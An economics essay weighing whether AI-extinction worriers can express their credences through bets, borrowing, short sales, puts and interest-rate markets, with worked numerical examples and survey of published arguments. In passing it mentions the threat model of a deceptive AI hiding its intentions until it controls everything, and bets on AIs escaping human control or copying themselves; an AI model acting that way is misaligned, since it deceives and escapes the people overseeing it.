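Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) that betting odds and similar methods can misstate a person's probability for an event if that person already has a stake in it. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining credences by bets at all. They imagine a monk who has opinions about what is likely but no preferences about what happens. He would have credences but no reason to favour one bet over another.

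We could compare risks without money by asking someone whether she would rather remove the risk of extinction from AI this century or a 5% risk of extinction from another cause. The two disasters are equally bad, so if she would rather remove the AI risk, her credence in it must be above 5%. But nobody can offer her this choice for real, so she loses nothing by answering carelessly, and bets were supposed to prevent careless answers.

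### Borrowing until the end

Caplan's argument about loans avoids the problem in the last row of the table, because the borrower spends the money before the catastrophe. It therefore works against some people, and how many depends on how soon they expect the catastrophe and how confident they are.

Take a woman who would be content to borrow at 5% a year if she were sure that the world would survive. If she thinks there is a chance h each year that it won't, she should be willing to pay up to

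(1 + 5%) ÷ (1 − h) − 1.

| Her credence in extinction | Highest rate she should pay |
|---|---|
| 10%, spread over 75 years | 5.15% |
| 20% within 10 years | 7.4% |
| 50% within 10 years | 12.5% |
| 90% within 5 years | 66% |

Caplan could fairly ask someone with the estimate in the last row why they hadn't taken out a bank loan, if they could get one. But many worried people would give the estimate in the first row, 10% by 2100, which gives them no more reason to borrow than their neighbours have.

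The interest rate is only part of the decision, because each extra dollar she spends this year is worth a little less to her than the one before. Suppose she expects the same income in two equal periods, can borrow at no interest, and gains the same amount of well-being from each doubling of her spending. If she thinks there is a chance p of extinction between the two periods, the best amount to borrow is p ÷ (2 − p) of one period's income. That is 5% of her income if p is 10%, and 33% if p is 50%. Even with an interest-free loan, a person who gives extinction a 10% chance should borrow modestly, because she has a 90% chance of surviving and having to repay it.

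Most people who fear extinction also have a better use for a loan than enjoying themselves before the end. In an essay from January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest that worried donors should borrow to pay for AI safety work now. This is a fairer challenge than Caplan's, because such donors say that safety work is urgent. Some of them could probably meet it by taking a larger mortgage. But few banks would make a large unsecured loan to someone who planned to give the money away and repay nothing for 15 years. Colbourn's trouble in getting credit suggests that unwillingness to borrow is not the only obstacle.

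People sometimes defend the worriers by pointing to the Cold War, when millions feared nuclear war without emptying their bank accounts, and we don't call them hypocrites. That is a fair reply to the demand for massive borrowing, but there is some evidence that fear of war affected people's finances. Chow and his co-authors consider the evidence in this area severely limited, but they mention a few studies in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less.

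Better evidence comes from people who learn something about how long they will live. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Sincere beliefs about death change how people plan, so we should expect at least some people who are very worried about AI to plan differently too.

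### Shorting the market

A person can spend the profits from a short sale only if the market falls while she is alive and money still has value. Cowen thinks this is likely, because most bad scenarios would include a period of visible trouble before the catastrophe. Many of the people he challenges expect no such period, because they think a deceptive AI would hide its intentions until it controlled everything that mattered.

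Cowen finds that reply absurd. He argues that if markets never fall before a catastrophe, then no future event will persuade even a few more investors of the danger, so the worriers are predicting that their own ideas will stop spreading. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he adds that anyone who already sees the danger should expect others to see it as incidents multiply. Someone who thinks the end will come too suddenly and secretly for anyone to notice has to explain how she knows about it now.

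This is a good question to ask people who are nearly certain of a sudden takeover. It has less force against someone who thinks a hidden takeover is merely possible, because she can base a 5% credence on general arguments without having seen any signs of one. Also, shares will fall only if investors both believe in the danger and decide to sell, and an investor who has become convinced that AI is extremely powerful might buy instead.

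Much of the financial advice from people worried about AI is to buy. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people concerned about AI safety have told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some recommend options that pay off if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will transform the economy, with some chance of extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks that AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He adds that shorting would be pointless if AI kills everyone. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a repost of an earlier essay, mentions the view that people who fear AI should own AI stocks, because an AI has to be powerful to be that dangerous.

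Cowen replies that purchases like these prove little, since shares normally earn a decent return even for someone whose theory about AI is wrong. He also points out, correctly, that a person can own shares and buy some puts as well, so we need to ask whether the puts would be worth their price.

Suppose the market stands at 100, and a put that lets its owner sell at 70 within the next year costs 0.5. If the market falls to 40, the put pays 30, or 60 times its cost. If we ignore smaller crashes, the put is worth buying when the chance of such a fall is more than 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of a crash this deep for ordinary reasons. The put costs more than this chance would justify because its sellers, like other insurers, want a profit. Now suppose two women both think there is a further 1% chance each year that AI will cause human extinction.

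- Ada expects that four in five such catastrophes would begin with a crash, early enough for her to spend the money. She puts the total chance of a crash at 1.8%, so she should buy.
- Beth expects this in only one case in five. Her total is 1.2%, so she should not.

They have the same p(doom), and each is acting sensibly on her own beliefs. Beth might still buy if she also thought an AI disaster could crash the market without killing everyone. But she would then be insuring against that kind of disaster, and someone who considered extinction impossible might do the same.

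Cowen correctly notes that if the world ended suddenly, a person who had bought puts with her savings would have lost nothing, because she would never have spent those savings anyway. This weakens his test. Sudden extinction makes both the puts and the savings worthless, so the possibility of it gives her no reason to choose one over the other, as with the investor considering a prepaid bet. Someone 90% sure of sudden extinction and someone sure of survival have equally good reasons to buy puts if they agree on how likely a crash is in futures where they survive.

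Timing is also a practical problem. Strange Loop Canon, a blog on economics and technology, notes that a short seller can lose everything while waiting for others to agree with her. If she sells $10,000 of borrowed shares and the market doubles before it crashes, she is down $10,000 and may have to give up just before the crash. Puts limit the loss to their price, and Cowen points out that she can buy new ones each year without guessing the date, but the premiums add up. One investor looking to insure against an AI disaster some 4 to 20 years away found that a fund designed to gain in turbulent markets had lost about 90% of its value in around five years. Even the Covid crash only returned it to its level of about three and a half years earlier.

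The blog's author first thought the worriers were wrong to say they had no way to bet, but he changed his mind. He concluded that someone who can't say what will happen or when has very little to bet on, although she can still stake her time and reputation on the claim. He also thinks the belief in a takeover that nobody could detect even an hour beforehand is unfalsifiable, which is a better criticism than pointing out that the believer has no short position.

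### What a person's conduct can show

Refusing a bet or a loan is still weak evidence about what someone believes. Suppose that 30% of people who sincerely expect a catastrophe within 20 years stop saving for retirement, compared with 10% of people who only say they expect one. If we initially think a man is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, learning that he has stopped saving raises the probability that he is sincere to 75%. Learning that he still pays into his pension lowers it only to 44%. Unusual behaviour that involves a sacrifice is much more informative than its absence, because most sincere people will go on living ordinary lives.

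Shorting the market would be even rarer. If 5% of sincere people and 1% of insincere people did it, finding that someone hadn't would lower the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 49%. A few people do make such trades. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about betting against 30-year US government bonds.

People's careers and donations are probably better evidence of what they believe, because they don't depend on what money will be worth after a catastrophe. Someone who leaves a well-paid job at an AI company to warn the public, or donates a tenth of her income to safety research, makes a sacrifice now. Even this evidence is ambiguous, since a safety job can be interesting and well paid, and bets like Colbourn's can be a form of publicity. A reader of Strange Loop Canon had met people who proudly said they weren't saving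 for retirement because of AI, but he observed that people have always found excuses for not saving.

A worried person's insincerity would not make AI any safer. A doctor who smokes may secretly doubt that smoking is dangerous, but patients can ignore his habits because there is plenty of other evidence about lung cancer. Sincerity matters more with AI because much of the published evidence consists of people's stated credences. If many of the researchers who answered "10%" would not act on that number in any part of their lives, we should give the surveys less weight, but that would not justify replacing 10% with a number near zero.

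### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

Instead of examining individuals, one could look at what all savers do together. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in their 2023 essay that if investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, long-term interest rates would be high. They start from a standard formula, also due to Ramsey:

r = ρ + σ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation); ρ is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it; g is the growth rate of the economy; and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years.

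The effect of extinction risk is easiest to see from the lender's side. Suppose she wants a return of 3% a year when repayment is certain. If there is a 2% chance each year that everyone will die, she gets her money back with a probability of only 98%, so she needs a rate r for which

0.98 × (1 + r) = 1.03,

which is 5.1%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction has added about two percentage points. Faster growth has a similar effect for a different reason. People who expect to be much richer later see little point in saving now, so borrowers have to offer them more. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

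Actual rates were far below this. After inflation, the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the British government sold a 50-year bond at −2.4% in 2021. Chow and colleagues' model gives 2.8% if AI never transforms the economy. It gives 5.9% if the chance that AI does so starts at 2% a year and rises to 4%, with a 15% chance of extinction when it happens. A 50% chance of such AI within five years would add 13 percentage points. They conclude that either investors think transformative AI is decades away, or markets are badly wrong and anyone who realises this can profit. They estimate that a 3-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term government bonds by 60%. Their shortcut is accurate only for small changes, and the true fall would be about 45%, but someone who had bet against the fund would still make a large profit.

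Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) have fairly good evidence that real interest rates respond to expected growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth, although the observations overlap and most cover only two or three decades. Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, also found a similar link using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They had no direct evidence that rates respond to extinction risk, since nobody has a record of how that risk has changed. They rely on the studies of people in Malawi and people with Huntington's disease, which show that individuals save and invest less when they expect to die sooner.

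Even if we accept the model, we can infer very little about p(doom) from interest rates. When Chow and colleagues changed the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Lenders want similar compensation whether they expect extinction or 30% annual growth, because a dollar repaid after extinction is worth nothing and one repaid after years of such growth is worth almost nothing to people who have become so rich.

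Critics replied on the same forum that the rate wouldn't reveal even the timing, because no trader can profit by correcting it. Normally, an investor who learns something before others can trade on it early and profit when everyone else finds out. But suppose a bond pays $100 the day after AI has either killed everyone or made money unimportant. The bond is worthless to whoever owns it on the last day, so nobody should want to buy it the day before, or the day before that. To profit from a bet on rising rates, a trader needs millions of ordinary people to expect the end and save less, early enough for her to enjoy her winnings. If she expects them to carry on as usual until it is too late, she is better off spending her money now than making the trade.

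Chow and his co-authors partly anticipated this. They answer that markets would fail to react only if the catastrophe came very fast and investors were slow to see it, and that a person who borrows gains whether or not anyone else recognizes what is coming. Both points are reasonable, but a few thousand borrowers can't move world interest rates. Low rates show that most savers aren't preparing for extinction or sudden riches, but they are much weaker evidence about what the best-informed investors believe.

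In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined how yields on US government bonds, the interest rates investors earn on them, changed around each of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If each release made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

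In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. The second reading is hard to take literally. Thirty such releases would have lowered the probability by nearly three points, so unless other news raised it, investors must have started with at least 3% a year in November 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Andrews and Farboodi call the effects large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

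Other economists think yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. One possible reason is that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions the assumption that falling yields mean pessimism about growth. If AI improved the government's finances, for instance, its bonds would be safer and investors would accept a lower return. The type of AI model may also matter. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on the same method, found that yields fall when companies release closed models but rise when they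 publish a model's weights.

These studies suggest that bond investors are watching AI, but they can't isolate the fear of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi prove that comparing the prices of two investments that pay out on the same future date can't reveal how likely investors think extinction is. Suppose investors come to believe that there is a 20% chance that everyone will be dead by 2040, and nothing else changes. The prices of a share and a bond that both pay out in 2040 would each fall by 20%, so the ratio between them would stay the same. Only the price of future money in terms of present money can change, and as the Ramsey formula shows, it also changes for many other reasons.

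### Bets that people can live to settle

Since money is useless after extinction, several people have looked for bets that would settle earlier. One proposal, posted on an online forum, is that people who fear AI should bet that governments will adopt protective policies, such as a moratorium on new data centres or a treaty between the United States and China. They would win money if the policy is adopted, when they expect to live longer, and lose money if it isn't, when they would probably have had less time to spend it.

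Suppose a woman gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing. She thinks she has a 90% chance of living to enjoy her savings if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. A ticket that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is worth buying at any price x for which

0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − x) > 0.9 × 0.5 × x,

which means any price up to 16.7 cents. Somebody who agreed about the 10% but saw no danger in AI would pay at most 10 cents. So the two of them can trade, and her willingness to pay extra does show that she thinks the moratorium would make her safer. But it shows only that she considers survival 1.8 times as likely with the moratorium as without it. She would pay the same 16.7 cents if she put her chances at 9% and 5%.

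People who discussed the proposal raised several objections. A worried person who wants money to reduce the risk, rather than for herself, may find it most useful when a policy has narrowly failed and there is still work to do, so perhaps she should bet the other way. Her stake also gives whoever takes the other side a reason to oppose the moratorium, and it locks up money she could have spent campaigning for it. And if many people paid 16.7 cents for a 10% chance, the market price would no longer be a good forecast of whether the policy would pass. These objections seem too small to rule out a modest bet, but they make such a bet a poor measure of anyone's p(doom).

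Caplan and Karnofsky bet on world output instead. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024 or at most half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would take average growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky isn't sure whether AI will bring riches or ruin, and these terms let him bet that it will bring one or the other. He breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to him in every case. It probably isn't, because $5,000 would matter more to him after the economy had halved than after it had quadrupled.

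The "famine" half of this bet is closer to extinction than anything in the August 2026 growth bet, but a halved economy could still recover. If either man dies before the result is clear, the stakes are void, so sudden extinction would pay nobody. Caplan has agreed that if AI systems that don't share human aims were producing huge amounts for their own purposes, this would count as output even if official statistics left it out. Karnofsky could therefore win in a world that people no longer controlled, as long as he and Caplan were alive, but the result alone would not show whether that was why he had won.

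The August 2026 bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's is only about growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* specifies that output per person means per human, in case official statistics count AI systems as part of the population. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. The odds he accepted therefore depend partly on how much good he thinks the charity could do once explosive growth has begun. The money might be urgently needed by then, or it might come too late to help.

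A win for MacAskill's side would still be some evidence about the risk of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone who shared that view and took explosive growth as a sign of rapid progress might raise her estimate of the risk as much as fivefold. But someone who thinks powerful AI will be easy to control could lose the bet to MacAskill without changing her estimate.

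Bets on warning signs would be more direct. One participant in the forum discussion offered to bet that an AI will be operating independently of human control by 2030. Sceptics and worried people could also bet ordinary money on the cruxes from the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, such as whether testers find that AI systems can copy themselves. These bets could be settled before any catastrophe, while the winners are still alive to collect. But even the best of those questions was expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two groups.
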